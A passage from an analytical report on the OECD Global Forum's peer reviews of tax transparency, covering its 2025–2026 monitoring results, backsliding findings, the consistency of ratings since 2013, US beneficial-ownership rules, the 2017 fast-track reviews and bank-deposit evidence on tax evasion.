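| In the process of being addressed | The jurisdiction has taken substantive but incomplete action | Report again | 111 |
| Has not been addressed | The jurisdiction has taken only preliminary steps or none | Report again | 29 |
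| No longer sufficiently material | The problem remains but no longer justifies further action | Usually nothing | 8 |

A draft law before parliament counts as substantive action, but consultations and internal discussions do not. Andorra, for instance, reported that it was designing an awareness campaign about inactive companies and considering changes to its law. The Group found that Andorra had not addressed the 2019 recommendation.

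If a jurisdiction has made no material progress more than three years after receiving a recommendation, it must submit a schedule for completing the work and report on it every year. By June 2026 this requirement applied to 17 recommendations in 10 jurisdictions. The extra reports matter because the next ordinary self-assessment may be far off, as with Andorra's and Bermuda's, which are due in 2028.

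The Group often closes a recommendation and issues another in its place, so a government gets credit for passing a law but still has more to do. In 2017 reviewers told Bermuda to make sure that information on the beneficial owners of trusts was available, and Bermuda changed its law in 2018. The Group provisionally accepted this in 2025 but asked Bermuda to monitor how the new rules worked.

### Results up to June 2026

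The forum published its first 25 monitoring reports in December 2025. The OECD's *New Global Forum report highlights global progress on transparency* (2026) announced an update on 19 June that added 14 jurisdictions, bringing the total to 39. The 39 jurisdictions had 217 in-box recommendations, 76 on law and 141 on practice. The Group considered 32% of these at least provisionally addressed, 51% in progress and 13% not addressed. It found the remaining 4% no longer material enough to pursue.

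This progress has been fairly slow, although the OECD describes it as continuous. In the first group, most second-round reviews began before the end of 2019, so many of the jurisdictions had had four years or more to act. The 32% figure also includes problems that jurisdictions have only partly solved. Of the 23 new recommendations, which went to 14 jurisdictions, 16 followed from older ones that the Group had just closed. In 13 of these cases, the jurisdiction still had to show that a new law worked in practice. In the other three, Belgium, Norway and Curaçao had each closed one legal gap, but the Group had found another.

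Four of the remaining seven new recommendations arose from partners' complaints about Bermuda, the Cayman Islands, France and Ireland, and three from findings of backsliding. Partners' comments were mostly favourable, but 13% raised at least one matter that required an answer. Another 17% came from members that had an agreement with the monitored jurisdiction but had not yet used it.

The first 39 jurisdictions may not be typical of their group. They averaged between five and six recommendations each, while the other 42 have 440 in total, or more than ten each. Having more recommendations does not prove that the other 42 have made less progress, but the reports published so far cover jurisdictions with fewer known problems.

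The OECD's June 2026 report states in a footnote that the forum has "exceptionally excluded" Russia from the monitoring process, but gives no reason. Russia's partners therefore get no new public information about its conduct, and the forum is not checking its existing ratings. If the forum ever monitors Russia again, it may lack evidence from the period of exclusion.

### The three findings of backsliding

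Backsliding means a jurisdiction has gone back on its commitment to some part of the standard. It can do this by changing its law, but in all three cases so far the jurisdiction was taking longer to answer requests.

Bermuda received 70 requests in 2023 and 2024 and answered only 11% of them within 90 days, according to the OECD's *Bermuda* (2025). A third were still pending. Bermuda said that the staff handling requests had faced an unforeseen increase in other work, and it did not expect the backlog to last. The Group told it to provide enough resources and to report by 31 March 2026. It also asked Bermuda to send status updates consistently, because partners had sometimes received one only after asking.

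The OECD's *Andorra* (2025) reports that the country received 113 requests and had fully answered only 29%, while 57% were pending. Partners withdrew five requests because the information would have come too late. Andorra had diverted all six of its exchange staff to other programmes. It already had a recommendation from 2019 to reply faster, so the Group added one on staffing and set the same deadline as for Bermuda. Andorra also said it had sent status updates at every stage of a request since 2018, but partners said the problem with updates persisted. Without their comments, the forum might have accepted Andorra's claim.

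The Cayman Islands handled more requests than the other two combined. According to the OECD's *Cayman Islands*, it received 230 and had fully answered 94.8% of them, but only 23% within 90 days and 70% within a year, which implies that about a quarter took more than a year. Half of the ten partners that commented criticised slow replies or poor communication. The Group issued one recommendation on timeliness and resources and another on communication. The Cayman Islands must submit a schedule and report on its progress on the first recommendation by 31 March 2027.

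### In-depth reviews

An in-depth review works much like a second-round review and usually includes a visit. The assessors focus on what has changed since the last report and can rely on earlier conclusions if the law and practice are the same.

A jurisdiction that asks for a supplementary review must show that its overall rating would probably improve, or that an element now rated below Largely Compliant would probably reach at least that rating. It normally has to wait at least a year after its last review, so that there is some evidence of how its changes work. The Group must approve the request, and approval does not guarantee a better result. The assessors can also examine other parts of the standard, which might discourage a jurisdiction that has fixed one weakness but suspects it has others. Ghana was the first jurisdiction to make a successful request after monitoring began.

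Simple changes in the law qualify for a quicker procedure. If State S removes an exemption that reviewers criticised, the secretariat can reassess the law without a full review, and the Group can then improve its determination on the relevant element. The rating stays the same until an in-depth review has examined the state's practice.

The Group can also order an in-depth review itself. It may do so because of backsliding, a persistent lack of progress, a complaint that points to a wider problem, or information from elsewhere, such as a report by the FATF. It needs only substantial doubt about whether a jurisdiction's rating still reflects its situation.

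### Why monitoring can lower a rating but not raise one

The Group cannot raise a jurisdiction's rating through enhanced monitoring, however much progress the jurisdiction makes, but it can lower the rating as a last resort. The OECD explains that changing a rating requires about as much certainty as the original decision, and that a desk-based exercise provides less certainty than a review with a visit. By itself, this reasoning would also rule out downgrades.

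The asymmetry makes more sense given who supplies the evidence. To raise State S's rating, the Group would have to rely heavily on favourable claims by State S, which wants the better grade. A downgrade concerns a deficiency that the forum has already established. State S's self-assessment may confirm that the deficiency remains, and such an admission is credible because governments rarely exaggerate their own failures. The rules also require the Group to open an in-depth review instead if it cannot determine the consequences of the inaction through a desk review.

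It is less clear why inaction should change a rating at all. If State S was Largely Compliant in 2019 despite a gap in its law, and the same gap exists in 2026, the original rating already reflects that gap. The OECD's handbook tells the Group to consider the cumulative effect over time. This is a good reason to lower the rating if thousands of new companies have used the gap since 2019. If nobody has, a lower rating would mainly punish State S for ignoring the forum.

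By June 2026, the Group had not lowered any ratings through monitoring, but this is weak evidence about its willingness to do so. Under the written criteria, the Group must normally have called for specific action in an earlier monitoring report before it can lower a rating over a long delay, and there were no monitoring reports before the first round.

When Andorra, Bermuda and the Cayman Islands backslid, the Group could have ordered in-depth reviews at once, but in each case it chose the milder option of a recommendation with a follow-up report. That is reasonable for a backlog that extra staff could clear in a few months, but it leaves the old ratings in place. Bermuda's Compliant rating on C.5, the element that covers timeliness, is still based on requests it received between April 2013 and March 2016. Backsliding alone does not allow the Group to lower that rating without a review.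 If Bermuda ignores the new recommendation, the handbook suggests that at least three years would pass before the Group could treat this as a persistent lack of progress.

### Thematic reviews

The forum can use a thematic review when many members have the same difficulty, when it changes the standard, or when its earlier reports are inconsistent on similar cases. Beneficial ownership would be an obvious candidate, since Andorra and Bermuda both still have open recommendations on it. Any member can propose a theme, but the Group and then the plenary must agree to it by consensus.

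Each thematic review needs its own terms of reference, timetable and assessment criteria. A panel would normally work from a desk, although the Group can arrange visits if it thinks written answers would not be reliable enough. The Group also decides in advance whether the results can change ratings. The main advantage is that reviewers would examine every member on the same question at about the same time. In an ordinary round, years can pass between the first report and the last, and reviewers may become stricter or more lenient in the meantime.

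The forum has been able to consider themes since January 2025, but the preparation takes time. According to the handbook, the forum might not complete any thematic reviews in the first four years.

### Whether a desk-based check can detect decline

The three findings of backsliding suggest that desk-based monitoring can detect slower replies quite well. Authorities can count late replies, and partners keep their own records of when they sent a request and when the answer came. Bermuda and the Cayman Islands both reported the deterioration in their own statistics. A visit might have revealed more about the causes of the delays.

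It is much harder to judge from a desk whether a government properly supervises companies. In 2023 Bermuda's company registrar sent questionnaires to 1,357 entities, 8% of the total, and reported that 95% complied with their obligations. The OECD noted that nobody appeared to check whether companies that returned the questionnaire kept the information. The Group therefore left the relevant recommendations open and asked for further progress in the next self-assessment. A visiting team could have asked the registrar's staff what they checked and met the firms that administer the companies.

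A decline in supervision may also not show up in the statistics for years. If State S stops inspecting company registers in 2026, its officials can still answer requests within 90 days with whatever the registers contain. State R will not notice the change until an entry proves out of date, and perhaps not even then. The forum's terms reflect this uncertainty, since even a recommendation it considers addressed remains "subject to a peer review".

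A monitoring check every two or three years can catch a problem that a thorough visit once a decade would miss. Bermuda's last full review was in 2017, so without monitoring the public might not have learned of the backlog. But someone still has to visit when the desk-based evidence is worrying or incomplete, and by June 2026 the Group had not ordered an in-depth review of any of the 39 jurisdictions.

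## The ratings given since 2013 and whether like cases were treated alike

The Global Forum first gave ratings in November 2013, when its members met in Jakarta and adopted them for 50 jurisdictions at once. The OECD's *Tax Transparency 2013* (2013) lists every element rating for all 50, next to the determinations on their law, so anyone can check whether jurisdictions with similar element ratings received similar overall ratings.

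### The first ratings and the latest

In 2013, 18 jurisdictions were rated Compliant and 26 Largely Compliant. Austria and Turkey were rated Partially Compliant, and the British Virgin Islands, Cyprus, Luxembourg and Seychelles Non-Compliant. The OECD (2026) published the latest second-round figures on 29 July, covering 135 jurisdictions.

| Overall rating | November 2013 (50 jurisdictions) | July 2026 (135 jurisdictions) |
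|---|---|---|
| Compliant or Largely Compliant | 88% | 91% |
| Partially Compliant | 4% | 6% |
| Non-Compliant | 8% | 3% |

The two columns look similar, but the 2013 figures leave out 14 jurisdictions that the forum had held back from Phase 2 because of gaps in their law. Counting those 14, only 44 of 64 jurisdictions, or 69%, had one of the top two ratings. The 2026 figures also leave out jurisdictions that have had only a Phase 1 review, but mostly because those jurisdictions receive few requests. The standard has also become stricter. Results have therefore improved by more than three percentage points, unless the grading has become more lenient.

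### How consistent the first 50 ratings were

A team of experts from member jurisdictions read the 50 reports side by side and proposed 550 ratings, one for each of the ten elements and one overall for each jurisdiction. They met six times between April and October 2013 and settled every rating by consensus. Apart from some statistics on the number of requests, they used only the facts in the published reports. They had instructions to leave the room when their own jurisdiction came up, but they stayed and kept silent because they were constantly comparing all the reports with each other. This was practical, but colleagues may be less frank about a country when its official is in the room.

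The overall ratings follow a pattern that has no exceptions.

| Ratings for the ten elements | Jurisdictions | Overall rating |
|---|---|---|
| All Compliant | 10, including China, France and India | Compliant |
| One Largely Compliant, the rest Compliant | 8, including Canada, Japan and the Isle of Man | Compliant |
| Two or more below Compliant, none Non-Compliant | 26, including Germany, the United States and the Cayman Islands | Largely Compliant |
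| One Non-Compliant | Austria and Turkey | Partially Compliant |
| Two or more Non-Compliant | British Virgin Islands, Cyprus, Luxembourg and Seychelles | Non-Compliant |

The team's guidance called for judgement and contained no such formula, but the results were about as regular as a formula would have produced. The later, disputed ratings of Ghana and the United States may look odd, but they also fit the pattern set in 2013. In the second round, Ghana had one Non-Compliant element and was rated Partially Compliant overall, while the United States had none and was rated Largely Compliant.

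If the forum favoured anyone, it probably did so in rating individual elements, where assessors have to judge how much harm a gap does. The law on ownership information (element A.1) needed improvement in 13 of the 50 jurisdictions. Nine of the 13 were OECD members, and all but Greece were still rated Largely Compliant on the element. Only one of the four non-members received that rating, while Hong Kong, Jamaica and Macao did not. If the forum had distributed the same ratings among the 13 at random, OECD members would have done this well about one time in 20.

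On powers to obtain information (B.1), however, the OECD members did worse. The law needed improvement in six jurisdictions. The three non-members, Bahrain, Jersey and Singapore, were rated Largely Compliant. Among the members, Austria and Turkey were rated Partially Compliant and Luxembourg Non-Compliant. The gaps behind these ratings differed in size, and the numbers are small. The ratings are not evidence of a general bias towards OECD members, though a member may still have been favoured in a particular case.

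A seat on the Peer Review Group did not guarantee a good rating either. Luxembourg and the British Virgin Islands both belonged to the Group in the year it approved their Non-Compliant ratings.

### Luxembourg after 2013

Luxembourg had the worst results of the 50. It was Non-Compliant on four elements (ownership information, access powers, exchange agreements, and the rights and safeguards of taxpayers and third parties) and Partially Compliant on three more. In *Luxembourg remains firmly committed to moving forward with transparency* (2013), its finance ministry called the overall rating "excessively harsh", particularly given the forum's earlier comments on its laws.

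The ministry was right that the forum had rated the law more favourably than the practice. In Phase 1, the forum had found six of the nine elements in place, two in need of improvement and only ownership information not in place. The low ratings came largely from practice. The gap between law and practice was even clearer in the British Virgin Islands, where many foreigners register companies. Its law was in place on eight elements and needed improvement on the ninth, accounting records. In practice it was rated Non-Compliant on accounting records, access powers and timeliness.

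Luxembourg then changed its law in 2014, requiring owners of bearer shares to deposit them with a custodian and adopting a new procedure for handling foreign requests. After a supplementary review, the forum raised Luxembourg's overall rating to Largely Compliant in 2015. By November 2025 Luxembourg was one of the few monitored jurisdictions that had asked to stop reporting because they believed they had dealt with all their recommendations. The OECD lists none of Luxembourg's earlier in-box recommendations as unaddressed or still in progress, and it accepts that replies have become faster. Luxembourg must still show that a recent change in its law works in practice.

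### Switzerland's delayed Phase 2

Switzerland had serious gaps too, but it never received a bad rating. Its Phase 1 review in 2011 found that ownership information and exchange agreements (A.1 and C.1) were not in place. Two such gaps normally kept a jurisdiction out of Phase 2. The OECD's 2013 list of jurisdictions held back from Phase 2 includes Switzerland, but a footnote, which none of the other 13 has, says its Phase 2 was "subject to conditions".

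Niue, a small Pacific island state, had only one element not in place, C.1, and the forum held it back without any such footnote. The forum may have had a good reason, since a country without workable agreements has little practice to examine. Still, these were the only two departures from the usual test among the 50 jurisdictions that had undergone only Phase 1, and the forum treated the richer country more leniently.

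The footnote did not speed up Switzerland's rating. A law that took effect in July 2015 required holders of bearer shares to identify themselves to the company. The forum admitted Switzerland to Phase 2 that year and rated it Largely Compliant in 2016, five years after Phase 1.

The comparison with Luxembourg is more troubling. Luxembourg lacked one crucial element in law, went on to Phase 2 and was rated Non-Compliant. Switzerland lacked two, so the forum kept it out of Phase 2 and did not rate it until it had changed its law. If the forum had rated Switzerland in 2013, both elements would probably have been Non-Compliant, and every jurisdiction with two such elements received the lowest overall rating. Switzerland therefore officially avoided the rating Luxembourg received, despite having larger gaps in its law. Reuters' *Luxembourg, Cyprus, Switzerland, Seychelles and BVI fail tax transparency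 test* (2013) nevertheless listed Switzerland alongside the four Non-Compliant jurisdictions. The forum later reduced the advantage of being blocked with a rule that gives blocked jurisdictions a Non-Compliant rating if they make too little progress.

### Gabon's lower ratings

Gabon's ratings fell without any reported weakening of its law. Its network of agreements lost its Compliant rating because the multilateral convention was still not in force there. Its ratings for accounting records and bank information also fell, from Compliant in 2016 to Partially Compliant in 2026.

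According to the OECD (2026), the ratings for accounting and banking were lower because the assessors had no detailed information on how Gabon supervised companies and banks or enforced their duties, and so could not confirm that the rules worked. The lower ratings therefore don't show that Gabonese banks were keeping worse records. The standard had also changed since the first round, when it did not require banks to identify the beneficial owners of accounts. All 50 jurisdictions rated in 2013 were Compliant on bank information, so the old requirement was evidently not hard to meet.

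Gabon may also have been treated more strictly than Austria was in 2013. The OECD's announcement mentions one Non-Compliant and three Partially Compliant elements for Gabon, the same numbers as for Austria, which was rated Partially Compliant overall. Gabon may have had other low ratings that the announcement does not mention. There is also a good reason to distinguish the two countries, because Austria was Compliant on timeliness, whereas most of Gabon's potential partners could not send it a request.

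Ratings rose in two other reports published the same day. The forum had barred Vanuatu from Phase 2 in 2013 and rated it Partially Compliant in 2019, but has now raised it to Largely Compliant for improving its law and supervision. Belize also rose from Partially to Largely Compliant, partly because it had assigned more staff to exchanging information. Gabon could make a large improvement just by bringing the convention into force.

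### The United States

The United States was rated Largely Compliant overall in both rounds, although its element ratings fell. In 2013, eight elements were Compliant and two were Largely Compliant. By 2018, only five were Compliant, and ownership information had fallen to Partially Compliant. The stricter standard explains part of the decline. According to the Tax Justice Network, the first-round report had already acknowledged that there might be no information in the country on the owner of a single-member limited liability company with no American tax connection, but ownership information was rated Largely Compliant in that round.

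In the second round, Ghana and the United States received the same rating on ownership information for different faults. Ghana had a company register, but 30% of companies had not filed with it, and 26% of registered companies were unknown to the tax authority. The United States had no comparable register and relied on tax filings, banks and other sources that covered only some owners. For example, American banks could treat a trustee as the beneficial owner of an account controlled by a trust. The equal rating makes some sense under a standard that accepts any source of information, but Ghana gets little credit for having built a register.

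The treatment of unratified agreements is harder to defend. In 2018 the United States could not exchange information with 38 of its partners, mainly because it had not ratified the 2010 protocol to the multilateral convention. All its ratings except the one for ownership information were at least Largely Compliant, so this could have lowered its ratings for agreements by at most one grade. Gabon's network rating fell from Compliant to Non-Compliant because it had not brought the same convention into force. The United States had agreements in force with 91 partners, so its failure affected a smaller share of its network, but a tax office in one of the other 38 was no better off than one that wanted information from Gabon.

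American law has since moved further from the standard on ownership. In August 2026, the Treasury followed its 2025 interim rule with a final rule that permanently exempts American companies from reporting their owners. Foreign businesses must still report their non-American owners, according to *Treasury repeals ownership reporting rules for US companies* (Fitzgerald, 2026). The Treasury says that the rule spares small businesses an administrative burden and that existing legal tools can trace owners (Parker, 2026, *Tax News & Views International Weekly*). It also plans to delete the information that companies have already submitted. Transparency campaigners say that this leaves the law largely ineffective.

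The forum had criticised the United States two months earlier, in its June 2026 monitoring report. The forum found that lawsuits and the interim rule had eroded earlier progress, and that nobody was enforcing penalties even against foreign companies that failed to report. *OECD Scolds US On Beneficial Ownership; Ratings Cut Unlikely* (Burroughes, 2026) quotes its finding that the rules on the beneficial owners of trusts were still incomplete, much as in 2018. The United States must report on its progress by 31 March 2027.

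### The Cayman Islands as a comparison

In 2013 the United States, the Cayman Islands, the Bahamas and Malta had the same ratings on all ten elements. Each was Largely Compliant on ownership information and accounting records, Compliant on everything else, and Largely Compliant overall. But American law needed improvement on both of the weaker elements, whereas the three smaller financial centres had the law in place and lost marks only for practice. The forum therefore gave the same ratings despite differences in the law, which is defensible if the effect on exchange was similar.

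In the 2026 monitoring, the United States and the Cayman Islands both had unaddressed recommendations and received the same deadline for reporting back. The forum found backsliding in the Cayman Islands, where replies had become slower, but not in the United States, where the government had withdrawn most of a law on ownership reporting.

One explanation is that, under the rules, monitoring compares a jurisdiction with its last full review. When reviewers examined the United States in 2018, the Corporate Transparency Act did not exist, so narrowing it has returned the country roughly to where it was then. The Cayman Islands, by contrast, had previously answered requests much faster. The United States also had existing recommendations on ownership, which the forum could repeat without issuing a new one. This applies the rules consistently, but it favours a country that started with a large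 gap, closed part of it between reviews and then reopened it.

David Wallace Wilson, a Geneva lawyer whom Burroughes quotes, expects no downgrade of the United States, at least not by the Global Forum. The lack of a downgrade would not prove favouritism, since the forum has not lowered any jurisdiction's rating through monitoring. A better test is whether it orders an in-depth review, which its rules allow on the basis of outside information such as a FATF report. The FATF visited the United States for a new evaluation in March 2026 (FATF, 2026). Pycraft (2026), in *FATF US evaluation 2026*, reports that the FATF rated the country "Low" on the transparency of ownership and placed it under enhanced follow-up.

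### The charge of leniency

The Tax Justice Network objects mainly to the forum's grading. It praises the forum's reports as detailed and uses them for its own Financial Secrecy Index, but says it reaches very different conclusions from the same facts. In 2018 the index ranked the United States second-worst and Ghana 95th. The index also factors in a country's share of the offshore market, which the forum's ratings deliberately ignore, so the two would differ even if the forum graded more strictly.

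Richard Eccleston and Richard Woodward, who study the politics of international tax cooperation, direct more of their criticism at the standard itself. They argue that the OECD's search for broad agreement spread rules that were too weak for the problem. Woodward also calls the outcome "mock compliance", in which governments formally adopt rules but do not change their behaviour. In the 2013 ratings, the forum gave Cyprus, Seychelles and the British Virgin Islands the lowest grade because of their practice, although none of them had an element missing in law. This partly answers the criticism, since reviewers can evidently detect mock compliance, at least when it leads to missing records or unanswered requests.

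The ratings better support a narrower complaint, that Largely Compliant covers too much. In 2013 Guernsey received that rating with two elements slightly below Compliant, and Jamaica received it with seven. The OECD's latest figures combine it with Compliant, which makes the results look even better. The OECD's *Global Forum annual report 2017* (2017) records that nearly all jurisdictions had reached a satisfactory level in the first round. Some, such as Luxembourg, did so through real reforms. But most jurisdictions can keep a Largely Compliant rating despite serious gaps, so the rating gives them little reason to close those gaps.

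The forum defends the consistency of its ratings by pointing to its common criteria and to precedent. It applies the same ten elements to every jurisdiction, and it delayed the first ratings until it could compare 50 reports. The regular pattern of the 2013 ratings shows that this worked well for the overall ratings. The defence is less convincing for individual elements, because the forum has no numerical test for how serious a gap is, and precedent helps only if two gaps are alike.

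The forum has sometimes spoken out about powerful members. In a report on automatic exchange, it stated that every jurisdiction it had asked to commit to the standard had done so "except the United States". The remark surprised the Tax Justice Network but did not affect the American rating, because automatic exchange is not part of the standard for exchange on request.

### Poorer members and the dispute over who sets the rules

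The same criteria can be harder for a poor country to meet. Gabon lost ratings partly because there was too little evidence of its supervision, and a small administration may struggle to produce statistics on inspections even if it carries them out. In 2013 every member also paid a flat membership fee of EUR 15,300, which was trivial for Germany but not for a small island state, plus an amount that depended on its gross national product.

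The forum worked with the World Bank, using British funding, on pilot projects to help Ghana and Kenya prepare for their reviews. Ghana was still rated Non-Compliant on timeliness in the second round, after requests had sat for months in its revenue authority before reaching the right office.

Poorer countries have had less influence on the results than the forum's principle of equality suggests. In 2013 the 30-member Peer Review Group included about a dozen financial centres, among them Jersey, the Cayman Islands and Singapore, but only two African members, Mauritius and South Africa. Small jurisdictions with a financial industry were therefore well represented, but not countries that had few officials to pursue the money their residents hid abroad.

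Some critics want the United Nations, where every state has a vote, to make tax rules instead of the OECD. Governments are negotiating a UN Framework Convention on International Tax Cooperation and are due to agree on a final text in mid-2027. Tax Justice Network's *The State of Tax Justice 2026* (2026) argues that the convention could create the structures for future rule-making, and criticises the United Kingdom and EU countries for failing to support an ambitious text. It suggests that these countries feel threatened by the prospect of decisions moving outside a group of rich countries, although it calculates that they would gain the most revenue from cooperation.

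The network estimates that the world loses US$583 billion a year to cross-border tax abuse. That figure includes profit shifting by companies as well as wealth hidden by individuals, so better exchange on request could recover only part of it. Although the forum's supporters can also point out that all its members already decide on an equal footing, the standard they apply comes mainly from OECD model texts, and an equal vote on a report gives a country less say if it had no part in writing that standard.

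A UN convention would not necessarily replace the peer reviews. If it led to new rules on exchange of information, the forum or another body would still have to check whether states followed them, and would face the same problem of rating different kinds of gaps on one scale. The convention would also need the large financial centres to take part. The United States withdrew from the negotiations in February 2025, so even if the rules are written more fairly, poorer countries may not get better access to information about American companies.

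## What the ratings lead to and whether behaviour changed

The Global Forum cannot fine a jurisdiction, cancel its treaties or shut its banks out of foreign markets. A bad rating therefore has practical consequences only if others, such as voters, other governments, lenders or customers, act on it. Whether behaviour has changed depends on which behaviour is meant. A government can pass the laws that reviewers asked for and still answer requests late, and tax evaders can move their money somewhere else even if the government answers every request.

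### How a rating acquires force

A bad published rating may be enough to prompt reform in a financial centre that values its reputation. The four jurisdictions rated Non-Compliant in 2013 had all reached Largely Compliant by 2017 through ordinary reviews. Luxembourg did so in 2015, before the G20 made the ratings a test for listing uncooperative jurisdictions. But the G20 had threatened sanctions before, so none of the four could be sure that a bad rating would bring only bad publicity.

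In April 2009, before the forum had reviewed anyone, the OECD drew up a list of 42 tax havens and required each to sign at least 12 treaties on exchange of information, as *The End of Bank Secrecy?* (Johannesen and Zucman, 2014) recounts. The G20 threatened economic sanctions against those that did not. Within five days every haven had promised to sign, and by the end of the year they had concluded more than 300 treaties. But many governments met the target in the easiest way. Almost a third of the treaties were with other havens, which does not help a country whose residents hide money abroad. Element C.2 makes this harder by requiring agreements with all relevant partners.

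The forum itself imposes no penalties, but other institutions have since attached consequences to its work. According to the OECD's *Tax Transparency 2017* (2017), multilateral development banks have written the forum's standards into their investment policies, and the European Union uses them to identify uncooperative jurisdictions. When the EU published its first list in December 2017, its criteria included a rating of at least Largely Compliant.

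It is less clear that private banks respond to the ratings. For *Banking bad?* (2024), Findley, Nielson and Sharman formed shell companies, which exist on paper but do no business, and used them to ask the world's internationally connected banks for accounts. Some of the companies suggested corruption, terrorist financing or tax evasion, and others looked harmless. *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions* (2021), an article by ICIJ, a network of investigative journalists, reports that banks were still accepting customers who might be at high risk of financial crime. Banks that overlook warning signs in a particular customer may not pay much attention to a grade for the customer's country. But a country grade is much easier to build into routine checks, so the experiment does not settle whether banks respond to the ratings.

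Customers who want secrecy put pressure on jurisdictions not to comply, and a low rating may even attract these customers. Johannesen and Zucman suggest that giving up bank secrecy might improve a haven's reputation and attract other business, such as investment funds, but they leave this question for later research.

### The fast-track reviews of 2017

The best test of these pressures came after journalists published the Panama Papers, a large leak of documents about offshore companies, in April 2016. That month the G20's finance ministers asked the OECD for objective criteria to identify uncooperative jurisdictions. They endorsed the criteria in July, asked for a list before the leaders' summit of July 2017, and said they would consider defensive measures against listed jurisdictions. Such measures can include higher taxes on payments to a listed jurisdiction.

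A jurisdiction had to meet two of three benchmarks, as the OECD (2017) explained in its report to the summit:

- a rating of at least Largely Compliant for exchange on request
- a commitment to begin automatic exchange by 2018
- participation in the multilateral convention, or a sufficiently broad network of other agreements

A jurisdiction that the forum had rated Non-Compliant, or had blocked after Phase 1 and not rated since, would count as uncooperative even if it met two benchmarks.

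The forum could not complete full reviews of all the weaker jurisdictions before the summit, so in November 2016 it adopted a fast-track procedure, open to 21 jurisdictions. An applicant had to show that its overall rating would probably rise if the forum assessed it again under the 2010 terms of reference. The secretariat drafted the report using input from other members, without assessors or a visit. The Peer Review Group and the plenary then had to approve it. The table shows the applicants and their results.

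| Status before the procedure | Eligible | Applied | Provisionally Largely Compliant | Provisionally Partially Compliant | No upgrade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partially Compliant | 12 | 7 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Non-Compliant | 5 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Blocked and unrated | 4 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 21 | 15 | 13 | 1 | 1 |

Jurisdictions were more likely to apply when their status alone could put them on the list. Under the overriding rule, this was true of the nine jurisdictions in the second and third rows, and eight of them applied. The 12 Partially Compliant jurisdictions could stay off the list by meeting the other two benchmarks, and only seven applied. The numbers are small, but the difference suggests that governments considered the risk of being listed as well as the rating itself.

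The applicants had made substantial reforms. The OECD mentions that some jurisdictions ended strict bank secrecy and bearer shares, improved access to accounting records, and tightened supervision of the duty to keep information. The Marshall Islands rose from Non-Compliant to Partially Compliant, and Panama and Guatemala from Non-Compliant to Largely Compliant. By the summit, six jurisdictions were still Partially Compliant. One applicant, Trinidad and Tobago, was still Non-Compliant, and it was the only jurisdiction that the OECD identified as having made too little progress.

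The list had only one name on it, which reflected both some success and easy criteria. The six Partially Compliant jurisdictions avoided it because the rating was only one of three benchmarks. The upgrades were provisional and rested on a desk-based check against the old standard, which did not require information on beneficial owners. Some upgrades did not last. Vanuatu, for example, went from blocked to provisionally Largely Compliant in 2017, then to Partially Compliant in its full review two years later. Micronesia kept its higher rating. Because the full reviews applied a stricter standard, Vanuatu's lower result does not prove that its provisional rating was wrong.

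The episode also helps to separate the effect of publicity from that of the threat of listing. Vanuatu's failure to qualify for Phase 2 had been public for years, and the forum already offered supplementary reviews to jurisdictions that had improved. The new elements in 2016 were a deadline with possible sanctions attached and a quicker way to get a better rating. The OECD credits the G20's call with progress that some jurisdictions would not otherwise have made. But the Panama Papers had also made secrecy more embarrassing, so the threat may not explain all of the progress.

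### Laws passed

The evidence that reviews change laws is fairly strong, because a report identifies a gap on a known date and anyone can check whether the legislature later closed it. RegFollower counts more than 1,600 recommendations in the second round. The jurisdictions monitored by June 2026 had at least provisionally addressed about a third of their recommendations and were working on half.

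The results for automatic exchange are similar. By late 2025 the forum had assessed the legal frameworks of 118 jurisdictions. Of these, 88 had brought amendments into force and together had addressed 735 recommendations. This standard is newer, so many governments were correcting recent laws, which is usually easier than dismantling an old system of bank secrecy.

Governments also joined agreements quickly once the G20 had made joining a criterion. In April 2016, 19 financial centres had not signed the multilateral convention and five had not committed to automatic exchange. By July 2017, the OECD reported that all five had committed and that nearly all of the 19 had signed the convention or asked to. The two exceptions it named were Antigua and Barbuda, and Saint Vincent and the Grenadines.

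These changes were not all due to the reviews. Havens signed most of their first treaties under the threat of 2009, before the forum had published any reports. The reviews were more useful for checking the quality of the treaties. According to Johannesen and Zucman, of 861 new treaties and treaty amendments that havens concluded between 2004 and mid-2011, reviewers had found 68% compliant and 13% not compliant by November 2011, and had not yet examined the other 19%.

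### Requests answered

Tax offices use exchange on request far more than they used to. Johannesen and Zucman cite an American audit report which found that the United States sent only 894 requests between 2006 and 2010, under more than 80 treaties. In 2008 a single Swiss bank admitted to having over 19,000 American clients with undeclared accounts. An evader was therefore very unlikely to be the subject of a request.

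The forum's members have since received nearly 450,000 requests, according to the OECD, or very roughly 30,000 a year. VATupdate's *Developing Economies Lead EUR 135 Billion Surge in Global Tax Transparency* reports that developing countries, which used to send few requests, sent 4,659 in 2024, 43% more than the year before. A tax office has little reason to keep sending requests if nobody answers them, so this growth is indirect evidence that the system works. But the forum also trains officials to send requests, and automatic exchange gives them more leads to follow. Either could raise the number of requests even if replies had not improved.

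Response times would be more direct evidence. The 39 jurisdictions monitored so far answered 70% of requests within 90 days, but that figure covers only 2023 and 2024, so it cannot show whether replies have become faster since the reviews began. The findings of backsliding in Andorra, Bermuda and the Cayman Islands show that replies can become slower after a good review. Even if the law stays the same, a competent authority can fall behind within months if its staff have to do other work.

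### Bank deposits as a measure of evasion

Nobody can observe evasion directly, so economists look for its traces in bank data. Johannesen and Zucman obtained restricted figures from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an institution owned by central banks. The figures show, for example, how much French residents held in Swiss banks in each quarter from late 2003 to mid-2011. They cover 13 tax havens and exclude deposits held by other banks. The basic model is:

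log(Deposits) = α + β × Signed + γ + θ + ε

"Signed" is 1 once a country and a haven have a treaty that allows exchange of information, and 0 before. γ accounts for lasting differences between pairs, such as the distance from France to Switzerland, and θ accounts for events in a given quarter that affected all pairs, such as the financial crisis. β measures how deposits changed after a treaty compared with pairs that had none. For deposits from non-haven countries, β was −0.1156, a fall of about 11%.

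This average understates the reaction of tax evaders, because companies and honest savers also hold deposits in havens. If evaders owned about half of the money, as Johannesen and Zucman assume, the evaders' deposits fell by roughly 22%. That is a noticeable response to a weak threat, though most of the evaders' money stayed where it was. As a check, Johannesen and Zucman ran the same analysis on deposits between banks, which have nothing to do with personal tax evasion, and found no effect.

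Much of the money that moved went to other havens. Each additional treaty a country signed raised its residents' deposits by about 1.2% in each haven with which it still had no treaty. Cyprus signed two compliant treaties between 2008 and mid-2011 and its deposits grew by 60%, while Guernsey signed 19 and its deposits fell by 15%. Total deposits in havens stayed at about $2.7 trillion. Johannesen and Zucman also describe a wealth manager who was secretly recorded advising one of France's richest people about $160 million in undeclared Swiss accounts. He suggested moving the money to Hong Kong, Singapore or Uruguay, which had not agreed to exchange information with France.

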